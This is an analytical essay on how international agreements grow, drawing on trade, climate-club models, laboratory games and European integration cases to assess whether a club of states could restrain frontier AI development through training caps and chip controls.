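Studies that compare treaties when they are first agreed have found little sign of a trade-off between the number of members and the depth of their commitments. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) cites two studies that found little support for one, and a third in which treaties with more members demanded more of them on paper. Negotiators may invite more states when a problem is easy, which could hide a trade-off, but the results undermine the claim that large agreements always start shallow.

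Bearce and colleagues asked what happens as an agreement grows. They studied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which began operating in 1948, and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced it in 1995. Their main sample has 681,086 observations, each recording one country's imports from another in one year between 1948 and 2012.

Bearce and colleagues used a gravity model, the standard way to estimate trade between pairs of countries. In its simplest form, trade rises with the size of the two economies and falls with the distance between them. They treated any trade between two members beyond what the model predicts as a measure of the agreement's depth. They controlled for lasting features of each pair, such as distance, and for anything that affected a country's overall trade in a particular year, such as a recession. They let the effect of membership vary with the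 number of members.

The GATT and the WTO both raised trade the most when they were smallest. With ten members, the GATT increased trade between any two of them by about 20 percent. By around 1964, when it had about 60 members, the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The WTO's effect was largest in 1995, when it had 98 members by Bearce and colleagues' count, and was no longer distinguishable from zero by 2005, when it had about 148. They put the WTO's 1995 effect at 0.39 on a logarithmic scale, or nearly 50 percent more trade. The coefficients they report imply about 0.67, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

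The GATT result is also weaker than the headline result, because the GATT's decline depends more on the choice of data and method, while the WTO's appears in most versions of the test. When Bearce and colleagues estimated both institutions together in the main sample, the GATT's decline was smaller than its margin of error. When they used a method that keeps pairs of countries with no trade between them, the GATT had no significant effect at any size, but the WTO still lost its effect as it grew. A second dataset, with fewer controls, shows a steep decline for both institutions when each is estimated separately, although the GATT's effect never reached zero.

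There are several other possible explanations.

- The number of members mostly rose over time, so the test cannot fully separate a large agreement from an old one. The yearly controls remove changes in a country's overall trade, but not a change in what membership itself is worth.
- Tariffs were very high after the Second World War, so the first cuts were easy and probably had unusually large effects. Bearce and colleagues themselves describe the early cuts this way.
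- Later members may have gained less because they exported farm goods and textiles, which the agreement covered poorly. The average would then fall even if the founders gained as much from one another as before.
- As almost every country joined, the remaining outsiders became an odd group to compare members with. Bearce and colleagues answer that their yearly controls account for this, at least in part.

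Written tariff commitments, however, became deeper as membership grew. According to Bagwell, Bown and Staiger (2016), eight rounds of negotiation brought the average tariff on industrial goods below 4 percent while membership rose from 23 to 161. If Bearce and colleagues are right, though, the extra trade those commitments produced declined.

They blame consensus decision-making, which gives every member a veto. Governments that could no longer raise tariffs turned to other measures, such as restrictive regulations and undervalued currencies, and the members could not agree to ban these barriers. Under the GATT, a government that lost a dispute could also block the ruling against it. The members did achieve a major reform in the round that created the WTO, but it took more than eight years and heavy pressure from the United States and the European Community.

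For AI, being unable to update a rule is a more serious problem than latecomers voting to loosen it. Consensus prevented members from undoing the tariff cuts, as Downs and colleagues would want, but it also prevented them from dealing with the substitutes for tariffs. A training cap needs updating too, because better algorithms make it less effective even if no member breaks the rules.

The danger can also come from founding members. The United States, which helped found both institutions, blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body until only one judge remained in December 2019, too few to hear a case. Because the United States was a founder, limiting membership would not have removed its veto.

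### Are the founders the keenest states?

Admitting states in stages produces deeper agreements because the states that want the strictest rules write the first ones. In AI, the states most willing to accept limits often have little to limit, and the two with the most to limit may not be among them.

Suppose that in the five-state example the two most reluctant states host most of the AI industry, so each one's restraint counts ten times as much as that of any other state. All five at level 2 produce 46 units of restraint. The three keenest alone, at level 7, produce only 21, so their strict club does less good than a weak agreement that includes everyone. If the fourth state joins them at level 7, the total rises to 91, so nearly all the value of starting small depends on one reluctant, powerful state joining later.

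Starting with the powerful pair has a different drawback. If the agreement requires unanimity, the pair settles on level 2, and the three keener states cannot tighten the rule when they join. Under a two-thirds vote, the newcomers could raise it to 4, but all five would have reached 4 together, so starting with the pair does not make the agreement deeper. It might still make an agreement possible sooner, since fewer governments would have to be persuaded.

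The two powers' refusal to act alone doesn't show how keen they are on an agreement, though, because the preferences in these models concern a rule that binds every member. When President Trump warned that stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States, he was objecting to American restraint without Chinese restraint. A government can hold that view and still prefer a strict limit on both countries to a race. Neither government has shown whether it does, partly because neither yet has a reliable way to check the other. If both turned out to want strict mutual limits, a two-power start would fit the theory well.

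The models are harder to apply to a club of the United States and its allies. The allies that make chips and chipmaking machines may want stricter rules than Washington does, but Washington would probably have the most influence over the terms. The models give no reason to expect a deep agreement from a small group whose strongest member is also its most reluctant.

Finally, the models give little or no weight to the harm from delay. In Downs and colleagues' model, newcomers join when they are ready, and until then the founders lose only the newcomers' cooperation. In the five-state example, each year the fourth state stays out means seven fewer units of restraint, or seventy fewer if it is one of the two powers. A state that spends those years building an AI industry while others hold back may also become less willing to join, since it will have more to give up.

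## Free-riding and penalties: models, simulations and laboratory games

A small start succeeds only if the reluctant states eventually join. They may prefer to free-ride on the founders' restraint, and they may also gain business from it. Bourany (2024) notes that a carbon tax in one country shifts economic activity and emissions to others through trade.

Economists have studied free-riding most closely for pollution and climate change. In their models, voluntary agreements stay small or require little of their members, but penalties on outsiders can change that.

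### Why voluntary agreements stay small

No court or police force can make a sovereign state keep a treaty. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore looked for agreements that hold together because each state's own interest keeps it where it is. Let M(k) be what each member earns when k states belong to an agreement, and O(k) what each outsider earns. The agreement is stable if

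M(k) ≥ O(k − 1) and O(k) ≥ M(k + 1).

The left-hand condition means that no member would gain by leaving if the other k − 1 stayed, and the right-hand condition that no outsider would gain by joining.

The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, has published a worked example with ten identical countries. Each country gains 10 for every unit of pollution that any country cuts, and pays q²/8 to cut q units itself. A country acting alone cuts 40 units, because each further unit would cost it more than 10. Members of an agreement also count the benefit to one another, so each of k members cuts 40k units.

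| Members | Cut by each member | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 360 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

When two countries have an agreement, a third earns 4,600 whether it joins or not, and the example assumes that it joins. A fourth would earn 5,600 inside and 6,200 outside, so it stays out. An agreement among all ten would make everyone much richer, but any one of them could then earn even more, 32,600, by leaving. The stable agreement of three achieves about 12 percent of the possible gain.

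Changing the number of countries, or the costs and benefits, does not make larger agreements worth joining. When a state joins k others, it raises its own cut from 40 units to 40(k + 1), and each of the others cuts 40 more. The world therefore cuts 80k more units, which benefits the newcomer by 800k but raises its costs by 200(k² + 2k). Its net gain is 200k(2 − k), which is positive if there is one existing member, zero if there are two, and negative if there are more.

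The newcomer's only reward is that existing members tighten their own limits when it joins, which they would not do under an AI treaty with a fixed training cap.

Other assumptions about costs and benefits change how many countries join. The FAO lists cases in which no country joins and cases in which every country might, but when many countries share a problem, most of them join only if full cooperation would barely improve on acting alone. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) calls this tendency toward small or shallow coalitions the small coalition paradox.

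### A tariff on everyone outside

Nordhaus proposed using tariffs to give countries a reason to join a Climate Club. Each member would price carbon dioxide emissions at or above an agreed minimum per ton and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of the goods' carbon content.

Governments more often discuss taxing imports according to the carbon emitted in making them. Nordhaus argues that this would put little pressure on outsiders. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so a border tax on electricity would hardly affect its coal plants. The proposals to bar goods made with uncertified AI have the same weakness, because they would not affect AI systems that a country uses only at home.

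To test the club, Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and ran 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. The model assumed that each region would maximize its own income after climate damage. The program repeatedly picked random groups of regions and let them join or leave the club if every region in the group would gain, until no such switch was left.

| Carbon price per ton | Tariff on outsiders | Regions that join, out of 15 |
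|---|---|---|
| Any price tested | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 2% or more | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with changing membership |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with changing membership |

The case of the United States illustrates why the tariff works. If the other rich countries were in a club with a $25 carbon price and no tariff, joining would cost the United States $8.2 billion a year. With a 4 percent tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion a year by joining. Of the $52.3 billion difference, $15.6 billion comes from avoiding the other members' tariffs and $36.7 billion from charging its own tariff to the countries still outside. Most of the difference therefore depends on some countries staying outside the club.

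The club fails at a carbon price of $100 because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the price, while the cost of paying the tariff stays the same. Most regions prefer to pay the tariff, which does little harm when the club has few members. An AI club with fixed penalties would face the same limit. If its rules were too strict, outsiders would rather bear the penalties than join.

Nordhaus also simulated the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that bound rich countries to emissions targets but had no penalty for staying out. Every simulation that began with the protocol's original members ended with no agreement.

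These results depend on generous assumptions. Outsiders do not retaliate, because governments have already changed trade law to forbid it. A small tariff also makes the country imposing it richer, so members can punish outsiders without hurting themselves. Nordhaus warns that such a club could endanger the open trading system, and he leaves open whether a conference or a few willing states would start it.

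### Which founders can make a club grow

*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) presents a model in which a core group of countries commits first, the others then decide whether to join, and those that stay out can retaliate. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would still choose to join.

If the EU and the United States are the founders, that price is $53 a ton, and world emissions fall by 18.6 percent. If China is also a founder, the price rises to $89 and emissions fall by 28 percent, about two-thirds of the cut that an ideal worldwide carbon price would achieve. If the EU is the only founder, the cut is about one-third of that ideal. In all three cases every country joins, so none pays the penalties.

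In the models of gradual admission, a club gets strict rules by leaving reluctant states out at first. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, it gets them by starting with the largest markets, because the threat of losing access to those markets persuades everyone else. For AI, the two approaches imply different founders, since most of the states keenest on strict rules are not the ones that others depend on for chips and models. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour take the founders' commitment as given, so their result does not show how to persuade a large power to become a founder.

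*The Club Approach* (Hovi, Sprinz and colleagues, 2017) simulates a climate club growing from a small core. Members must spend at least 1 percent of national income on cutting emissions. A few enthusiastic countries do so before anyone else, but give up if the club ends up leaving them worse off than no club would. Other countries join only if membership benefits them. To attract them, members trade with one another on better terms, which are worth more as the club grows, and can promise to cut emissions further if a particular country joins. The countries easiest to persuade join first, which makes the club more attractive to the next.

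The United States or the EU could start a successful club alone under some conditions, but China could not. If the United States and the EU started one together, they could often draw China in. Trade benefits and promises to do more in return made each other more effective. But quarrels between members over other matters reduced the club's chances of success, which is a serious problem for any AI club that needs both the United States and China.

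A preliminary simulation suggests that several clubs may work better than one. *Explore the possibility of advancing climate negotiations* (Dai, 2023) simulated 27 regions that learn how to negotiate. The five largest emitters began in the same club in one version, and in separate clubs with smaller partners in the other. After a century, warming was more than 0.8°C lower with separate clubs, economic output was almost the same, and more of the regions had ended up in one group. Dai could not explain the result, and the two versions also assigned the smaller regions differently, so the result is only a reason to test the idea further.

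### Rewards, penalties and a growing danger

A club can reward members or penalize outsiders. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compares these policies in a model with 12 regions. Under the first, members shared technology and traded more freely, which raised their income from production by up to 0.6 percent. Under the second, outsiders faced sanctions at the same rate.

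Sanctions on outsiders and benefits for members produced clubs of similar size. Sanctions reduced emissions more, while benefits left the world better off overall. Using both gave the largest club and the lowest emissions. When members had to bear half of the losses they imposed on outsiders, sanctions attracted fewer members and emissions rose.

The model also includes a temperature beyond which climate damage may suddenly double. In the simulation, this danger drove some countries out of the club, because members responded by cutting emissions more, which made it more attractive to be outside. India left around 2046, when the risk first appeared, and a group of other Asian countries left after the damage had happened. The rich regions stayed, but a club of rich regions alone would have reduced emissions hardly more than no club at all.

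The climate model gives a reason to doubt MIRI's hope that a clearer danger will bring rivals together, at least when outsiders can rely on the members to reduce the danger for them. Outsiders can partly do so with AI-enabled fraud or cyberattacks, but not with a catastrophe that one careless developer could cause.

### Agreements that wait for enough members

Many treaties take effect only after a certain number of states have ratified them. In theory, such a minimum-participation rule can stop free-riding. Suppose the treaty in the FAO example takes effect only if all ten countries join. All ten then have good reason to sign, because a country that refuses earns 3,800, as it would without a treaty, instead of 20,000.

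If one country refuses anyway, the other nine would each earn 16,600 by going ahead without it but only 3,800 by giving up. If the tenth expects them to drop the rule and go ahead, it refuses and earns 32,600.

A minimum participation requirement can also give one state a lot of bargaining power. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by industrialised countries that together produced 55 percent of the group's 1990 emissions. After the United States withdrew, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which ratified it in 2004, a few months after the EU agreed to support Russian entry into the WTO.

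Laboratory experiments suggest that people are less willing to tolerate free-riders than the countries in these models. In a 2009 experiment, Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl put volunteers into groups of four. Each player could join an institution that forced its members to contribute fully to a common fund, from which all four benefited. The institution started only if everyone who had joined voted for it. Selfish players should have accepted an institution with two or three members and let the others free-ride. But the volunteers often voted against an institution that left somebody out, even though they would have earned more with it than without it. The institutions that did start usually included all four players.

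If governments behaved like these volunteers, a minimum-participation rule would be a more credible threat than the FAO numbers imply. Fewer small clubs would also get started, because potential founders would refuse to go ahead without the others. But the volunteers were playing for modest sums and answered to nobody. A government that let a useful treaty collapse in order to punish a free-rider would have to justify that decision at home.

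Another experiment, which Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published in 2012, tested cooperation to avoid a catastrophe. Players lost heavily if their group's total contribution fell below a threshold. Groups usually reached the threshold when they knew exactly where it was, but fell short when they knew only the range it lay in. AI negotiators face similar uncertainty, because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before losing control of it would be catastrophic. A training cap set at a definite number of FLOP could give governments a common target, but they still would not know whether that target was safe.

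### How much access an AI club must control

In the earlier free-riding example, a state that joined a club lost 10 through restraint and gained 3 in safety, which left it 7 worse off.

Suppose access to advanced chips, models and foreign markets is worth 40 to this state, and the club controls a share s of that access and denies it to non-members. The state then loses 40s by staying outside, so it joins if 40s is more than 7, or s is above 17.5 percent.

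The figure is low because access is worth so much more than compliance costs. It changes quickly with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Share of access the club must control |
|---|---|
| Starting example | 17.5% |
| Rules half as strict | 2.5% |
| Rules twice as strict | 85% |
| The outsider sees only an even chance that the club will carry out its threat | 35% |
| The outsider can replace half of what the club denies it | 35% |
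| The outsider expects to gain 33 or more by racing ahead | No share is enough |

The rows on strictness assume, as in the FAO example, that safety benefits rise in proportion to restraint and costs rise with its square. Doubling the restraint raises the cost from 10 to 40 and the safety benefit from 3 to 6, so the penalty has to exceed the difference, 34. A club that could easily get more states to accept a duty to report incidents might fail completely with a tight limit on training.

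An outsider has more reason to doubt that members will impose a penalty if it hurts them too. A tariff raises revenue for the government that charges it, but a ban on chip exports loses sales for the country that imposes it. Suppose the club controls 30 percent of access, so that an outsider loses 12 by staying out, and a single chip-exporting member supplies half of that access. This member would lose 5 by refusing to sell and gain only 3 in safety if the outsider gave in, so it would rather sell. The club's share would then fall to 15 percent, and the outsider would have no reason to join. The other members could prevent this by compensating the exporter, and they would have a reason to, because the outsider's restraint would make them safer as well.

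The outsider may also have something the members need. China, for example, refines most of the world's rare earths, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. If it withheld shipments in retaliation, the members would lose more by enforcing their rules.

Penalties also weaken if the outsider can build its own supply. For the same club with 30 percent of access, joining costs the outsider 7 a year, or 70 over ten years. Staying out costs 12 a year at first. If, after two years, domestic factories replace two-thirds of what the club withholds, the loss falls to 4 a year, and staying out costs 56 over the decade plus the cost of the factories. If the factories cost less than 14, the state stays out and the club permanently loses most of its leverage. If they took six years to build, staying out would cost at least 88 and the state would join.

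The penalty must therefore last longer than the outsider needs to find a substitute, and both better algorithms and open-weight models shorten that time.

The estimate of computing capacity quoted earlier is a rough guide to real shares. If capacity were all a club could offer, a club led by the United States would easily pass the 17.5 percent threshold. China alone, with about 15 percent, would fall just short, and a club without either country would have at most 10 percent. The middle powers in the chip supply chain have more leverage than their capacity suggests, but the outsiders they could most easily bring in are countries with no frontier developers.

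### Races and the least careful developer

The starting example leaves out what a state might gain by winning a race to build the most advanced AI. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) builds on a model in which two developers keep racing even though both expect racing to leave them worse off.

An invented example shows how two developers can end up racing even though both expect to lose by it. The winner takes 80 percent of a prize worth 25 and the loser gets the rest. Building the system costs the winner 10. There is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe, in which nobody gets the prize and each developer loses 50, an expected loss of 10. The winner can therefore expect 16 from the prize, minus 10 for building and 10 for the risk, a net loss of 4. The loser can expect 4 from the prize minus 10 for the risk, a net loss of 6. Both would have zero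 if neither raced, but a developer that believes the other will race is better off winning than losing.

The risk of catastrophe does not discourage either rival from racing, because a catastrophe would harm the loser just as much as the winner. Convincing a government that AI is dangerous may therefore not be enough to stop it racing. The government also has to believe that its rival will stop.

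Kapelko proposes an intermediary that would help developers share computing power and data, charge them a fee, and spend the money on safety research. Developers would join because cooperation would be worth more to them than the fee. But sharing would also speed up the race, and if the research made AI more capable as well as safer, the scheme could do more harm than good. A club that rewards its members with advanced chips has the same problem, because a new member could use the chips to build what the club wants to prevent, unless inspectors can check how they are used.

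Penalties can slow careful developers as well as reckless ones. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models developers who choose between taking safety precautions and skipping them to go faster. If skipping them doubles a developer's speed, the paper's formulas give three outcomes. When the chance of disaster is above about 83 percent, developers choose safety without outside pressure. Between 50 and 83 percent, the group would be better off if everyone were careful, but recklessness spreads anyway. Below 50 percent, the model treats recklessness as best for the group, but it counts only the reckless developer's own losses. If the disaster also harmed everyone else, safety would be better for the group at much lower risk.

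In this model, developers who match their rivals' recklessness or care do not make the race any safer. Careful developers can also punish reckless ones by slowing them down, though this slows the careful developers too. When the prize is large and the punishment is strong enough to bring both sides to a standstill, careful development prevails throughout the middle range. Rewarding other careful developers by helping them go faster can also work, and in several of the cases Han and colleagues examined, it did so without holding back innovation.

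To restrain a rival with a penalty that stops both sides, a club has to accept a long delay in its own AI development. Governments that fear falling behind are unlikely to accept that delay unless they can see that the rival has stopped too.

These results make the choice of founders harder when safety depends on the least careful developer. A club without any leading developer could recruit dozens of countries without restraining anyone able to cause the worst accidents. A club led by the United States could offer or withhold a great deal, but China, the outsider it most needs, has the largest home supply among outsiders and the most to gain from winning. If China values leading the race at 33 or more on the scale above, the club could control all foreign access and still fail to bring China in.

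A club that includes every leading developer has few others to recruit, so its penalties have to stop new developers from emerging and keep the founders from leaving. Chip controls can do the first well as long as few countries can make advanced chips, but they are poorly suited to keeping the United States and China in the club, because no other country could make either comply. Each would have to be deterred from leaving by the other's threat to start racing again.

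One advantage of a two-member agreement is that it ends if either member leaves, so neither can quit and still benefit from the other's restraint. In the FAO example, each of two countries earns 4,000 with an agreement and 3,800 without one, so either would lose 200 by leaving. This protection disappears if one side can cheat for months without the other noticing.

A minimum-participation rule is also more believable for AI safety than for pollution. Nine countries that cut emissions do some good without the tenth, so they are tempted to go ahead without it. If a single uncontrolled AI system could undo everyone's efforts, the others have no such temptation, and they would carry out a threat to abandon the agreement unless all join. But any state with a leading developer can then hold up the agreement and demand concessions for signing. As the cost of training falls, more states will be able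 to do so.

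## European clubs that grew and clubs that stalled

European governments have often formed the kind of groups that the models simulate. Since 1951, some have gone ahead without their neighbours on coal, currencies, borders, police data and taxes. Some of those neighbours later joined, and others never did.

### Kölliker's theory

Alkuin Kölliker (2001), in *Bringing Together Or Driving Apart the Union?*, attributed the difference to the kind of good the inner group produces. If members can keep the benefit to themselves, a reluctant state loses something by staying out and will tend to join. If outsiders enjoy the benefit anyway, they can free-ride. It also matters whether each extra user makes the good more useful, as when another country contributes to a shared police database, or less useful, as when another herd grazes on a common pasture.

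A club therefore attracts outsiders most strongly when it provides an excludable network good, which members can withhold and which improves as more states join. It attracts them least when it provides a common-pool resource, which outsiders can use and deplete. Four other types of good rank in between.

Kölliker examined four European policies. Monetary union, the Schengen area and the Dublin Convention of 1990 had each drawn in most of the states that hesitated. The Dublin Convention decides which country must examine an asylum claim, so a state outside it risked receiving claims from people a member had already turned down. The fourth policy, tax harmonisation, had made very little progress. If a few countries agree on a minimum tax on savings, money can move to countries outside the agreement, which then collect more tax and so have a reason to stay out.

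Kölliker's 2006 book extended the test to 15 cases from five policy areas over roughly the 15 years to 2000. The results again supported the theory. The book also argued that founders are more willing to start an inner group when they expect others to join.

Holzinger and Schimmelfennig's *Differentiated Integration in the European Union* (2012) describes this as the most comprehensive study of the subject but points to cases its theory cannot explain. Britain, for example, joined an EU agreement on social policy because a new government with different convictions took office in 1997. The theory leaves out such convictions, as well as governments that want to join but expect to lose a referendum.

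Holzinger and Schimmelfennig also describe a model by Christian Jensen and Jonathan Slapin in which an inner group can discourage outsiders from joining even when it can deny them its benefits. Without the reluctant states, the group's middle voter prefers stricter rules, so the group adopts them, which makes it harder for those states to join later. In the earlier five-state example, the fourth state would have accepted a rule at level 7 but not the level 8 that the founders would have chosen.

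An AI club could produce several of these goods at once. Mutual recognition of safety tests would be an excludable network good, while protection from a catastrophe is a public good. Investment by AI companies resembles the tax base, because developers can move from states with costly limits to states with none. Under Kölliker's theory, a club for mutual recognition of tests should grow, and one that only limits training should have as much trouble as tax harmonisation.

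The table sets out the main European cases.

| Group | Founders | Members now | What outsiders lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and Steel Community, now the EU | 6 in 1951 | 27 | Equal access to a large market, and a vote on its rules |
| Schengen area | 5 in 1985 | 29, including 4 outside the EU | Travel without passport checks |
| Euro | 11 in 1999 | 21 | Cheaper cross-border payments, and a vote at the central bank |
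| Prüm police-data treaty | 7 in 2005 | Main parts became EU law in 2008 | Searches of other members' police records |
| European Public Prosecutor | 20 in 2017 | 25 | Very little |
| Common divorce rules | 14 in 2010 | 17 | Very little |
| Unitary patent | 25 in 2011, of which 17 began in 2023 | 18 in 2024 | Very little |
| Financial transaction tax | 11 in 2013 | Abandoned in 2026 | Nothing, and they could gain business |
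| European Defence Community | 6 in 1952 | Never began | Never began |

### The six and their rival

Britain declined to join the Coal and Steel Community and withdrew from the talks that led to the common market of 1957. In 1960 it founded a rival club, the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), with Austria, Denmark, Norway, Portugal, Sweden and Switzerland. EFTA removed tariffs on industrial goods between its members but let each set its own tariffs on imports from other countries. It imposed much lighter obligations than the common market did, but it also gave its members a smaller market, of about 90 million people against 170 million.

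Britain applied to join the six in August 1961, little more than a year after EFTA began work. The six were cutting tariffs on one another's goods but not on Britain's, and their economies were growing faster. The United States was also encouraging Britain to join. France vetoed the application in 1963 and blocked a second one in 1967, so Britain entered only in 1973, along with Denmark and Ireland. Five of EFTA's seven founders eventually left it for the larger club.

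According to *Eastern enlargement and differentiated integration*, Britain and the Nordic countries were wealthy enough to stay out at first. The poorer countries of central and eastern Europe, which applied in the 1990s, had no credible alternative to joining, and trade with the EU mattered far more to them than to the EU. Ten countries joined in 2004, two in 2007 and Croatia in 2013. Britain left in 2020.

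EFTA is the nearest European parallel to a rival AI organisation led by China. It lost most of its members to what is now the European Union, which had stricter rules and a bigger market. This suggests that outsiders will accept demanding rules if access is valuable enough. But Britain had to wait more than eleven years after first applying, because France, a founding member, opposed its entry. The leaders in AI are only months apart, so even a much shorter delay could make entry pointless.

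### Schengen and the euro

Schengen began in 1985 as a treaty among France, West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg to remove passport checks at their common borders. They signed it outside European Community law, partly because governments disagreed about whether the Community had the power to abolish border controls and partly because the five did not want to wait. The checks ended in 1995. By 1997, thirteen of the EU's fifteen members had signed, and in 1999 the Treaty of Amsterdam brought the arrangement into EU law.

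Thomas Gehring's 1998 study of Schengen, on which Kölliker built, explains how the treaty changed outsiders' choices. A government could no longer hope for passport-free travel on its own terms, because it had to join and accept the Schengen rules. Members also tightened checks at their outer borders, which left outsiders worse off. These changes gave governments a reason to join if their preferences were already fairly close to the Schengen rules.

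Existing ties between outsiders also affected which states joined. Denmark, Sweden, Finland, Norway and Iceland already shared a passport-free zone. A Schengen border would have divided it, so all five joined together, although Norway and Iceland are not in the EU. Ireland had a similar arrangement with Britain and wanted to keep its border with Northern Ireland open, so it stayed out when Britain did. An AI club might likewise gain or lose several states at a time, as each follows the partner it depends on most.

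The euro grew from 11 members in 1999 to 21 in January 2026, when Bulgaria joined. That growth is less impressive because all ten later members had committed by treaty to adopt the currency. Only Britain and Denmark had a legal right to refuse, and neither joined. Danish voters rejected the euro in 2000 by 53.2 percent to 46.8. Sweden has no such right, but it can stay out indefinitely because a country must first join an exchange-rate scheme, which is voluntary.

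Kölliker counted monetary union as a success in 2001, but in 2012 Holzinger and Schimmelfennig treated it as a case against the theory, because the euro had not attracted the states that had opted out. They attributed this to governments' fear of losing referendums. Some states may also have stayed out because they lost little by it. Denmark, for example, ties its krone closely to the euro, so its exporters get one of the main benefits of membership, low exchange-rate risk. However, the country has to follow interest rates on which it has no vote.

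### Police data and prosecutors

In 2005, seven states signed a treaty in Prüm, Germany, that let their police search one another's DNA, fingerprint and vehicle records. EU law took precedence over the treaty, which any EU member could join. Three years later, the EU's governments unanimously made the treaty's main parts law for all members.

This is probably the closest European model for sharing AI incident reports, where governments also have to give information to receive it. But police forces already kept the records, so the agreement required little new restraint.

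The European Public Prosecutor's Office investigates fraud against the EU budget. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2013. When governments could not agree unanimously, 20 of them went ahead in 2017 through enhanced cooperation. The Netherlands and Malta joined in 2018, Poland and Sweden in 2024, and Hungary in July 2026. The two remaining EU members, Denmark and Ireland, have standing opt-outs from EU justice policy. The office's rules therefore became ordinary EU law, which every future EU member will have to accept.

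Kölliker's theory would not predict the growth of the European Public Prosecutor's Office, because less fraud benefits everyone who pays into the common budget, including states that refuse to let European prosecutors work on their territory. Changes of government seem a better explanation in at least one case, since Poland applied to join three weeks after Donald Tusk replaced a government that had refused to take part. The office's growth shows that states may join a club that produces a public good, but the founders may have to wait years for other countries to elect governments willing to join.

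### An army that one founder refused

The European Defence Community was the most ambitious of these clubs. The six members of the Coal and Steel Community signed its treaty in May 1952. According to *Getting Serious about European Defence Integration* (Fabbrini, Goulard and colleagues, 2025), members would have merged their armed forces under a common executive and budget, and none could have kept a national army except for use outside Europe. France proposed the scheme so that West Germany could rearm against the Soviet threat without having its own army.

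The treaty could take effect only if all six ratified it. West Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg did. In August 1954 the French parliament voted 319 to 264 to postpone ratification indefinitely, and Italy never ratified. Fabbrini and colleagues explain that opponents in France objected to any German rearmament, to the loss of sovereignty and to American influence over the force through NATO. Elections in 1951 had strengthened those opponents. Stalin's death in 1953 also made a Soviet attack seem less likely than it had when France proposed the plan.

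Requiring every founder to ratify an agreement deters refusal only if each state prefers the agreement to whatever would replace it. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned of an "agonizing reappraisal" of American policy if the European Defence Community treaty failed, but American troops stayed in Europe after it did.

Britain's foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, began looking for alternatives to the European Defence Community within days of its collapse, according to Verfassungsblog's *On Reviving the 1952 European Defence Community* (2026). In October 1954 governments agreed to create Western European Union, a defence organisation that included Britain but was much looser than the one it replaced. All its members had ratified the agreement by May 1955. West Germany kept its own army, joined NATO, and promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its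 territory, and an agency would check that it kept this promise.

The European Defence Community is the European case that most resembles an AI pact between rivals. France and Germany had fought three wars between 1870 and 1945, and the treaty would have put the most dangerous capability of each under common control. It failed two years after it was signed, and by then the danger that had inspired it seemed less urgent. An AI treaty signed after a serious accident could face the same problem if ratification were slow.

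### A tax and a patent

The financial transaction tax would have taxed trades in shares, bonds and derivatives at a low rate. Britain and Sweden objected to an EU-wide tax, so in January 2013 the Council, where member governments vote, authorised eleven states to go ahead without the rest. The eleven included Germany, France, Italy and Spain, so the group had economic weight.

Trading can easily move to another country, however. Sweden taxed share trading in the 1980s but repealed the tax in 1991, after much of the trading had moved to London. To prevent a repeat, the Commission designed the new tax to reach some trades outside the participating states. In September 2013 the Council's legal service concluded that this exceeded those states' jurisdiction.

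The eleven also disagreed, and each could veto the details. In 2014 ten of them settled for a narrower tax on shares and some derivatives, to begin in 2016, but they never agreed on a text. Estonia left in 2016, and the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2026. Cutting the number of governments from 27 to 11 had removed the open opponents, but those left still wanted different taxes.

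A club that limits AI training would face the same two problems. Its developers could move abroad, and any rule that still applied to them there would invite a legal and diplomatic dispute.

The unitary patent has done better, though slowly. It lets an inventor obtain a single patent for all the participating countries. Spain and Italy objected that the scheme used only English, French and German, so in 2011 the other 25 EU members went ahead without them. Italy joined in 2015, but the patent could not start until enough countries had ratified a separate agreement on a common court. It started in 17 countries in June 2023, and Romania became the eighteenth in 2024. Poland chose to wait and see because it feared the system would harm its economy.

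Countries lose little by staying out of some European clubs. Spain is outside the unitary patent system, but a Spanish company can still buy a unitary patent and enforce it in all the participating countries, while firms selling only in Spain do not have to worry about unitary patents held by foreigners. Countries have similarly little reason to adopt the common divorce rules, which settle which country's law applies when a couple has links to several. The rules started with 14 countries and gained three in the following eight years.

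### How long states stay out

*Die differenzierte Integration und die Zukunft der Europäischen Union* (Schimmelfennig and Tekin, 2023) tracks every exemption from the EU's treaties since 1958. It counts one state's continuous absence from one policy as a single exemption, such as Denmark's absence from the euro since 1993. By early 2023, nearly 90 percent of the exemptions that arose when new states joined had ended, but more than 40 percent of those that arose when the EU took on core powers of the state, such as currency and border control, were still in force.

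The first figure is a poor measure of how strongly an inner group attracts other states, because most enlargement exemptions are designed to lapse on a fixed date or when the new member meets a condition. The chapter *Mapping Differentiated Integration* similarly finds that most opt-outs end within a few years, apart from those of a small, stable periphery, mainly Denmark and Britain. For a treaty without such deadlines, the second figure is the better guide.

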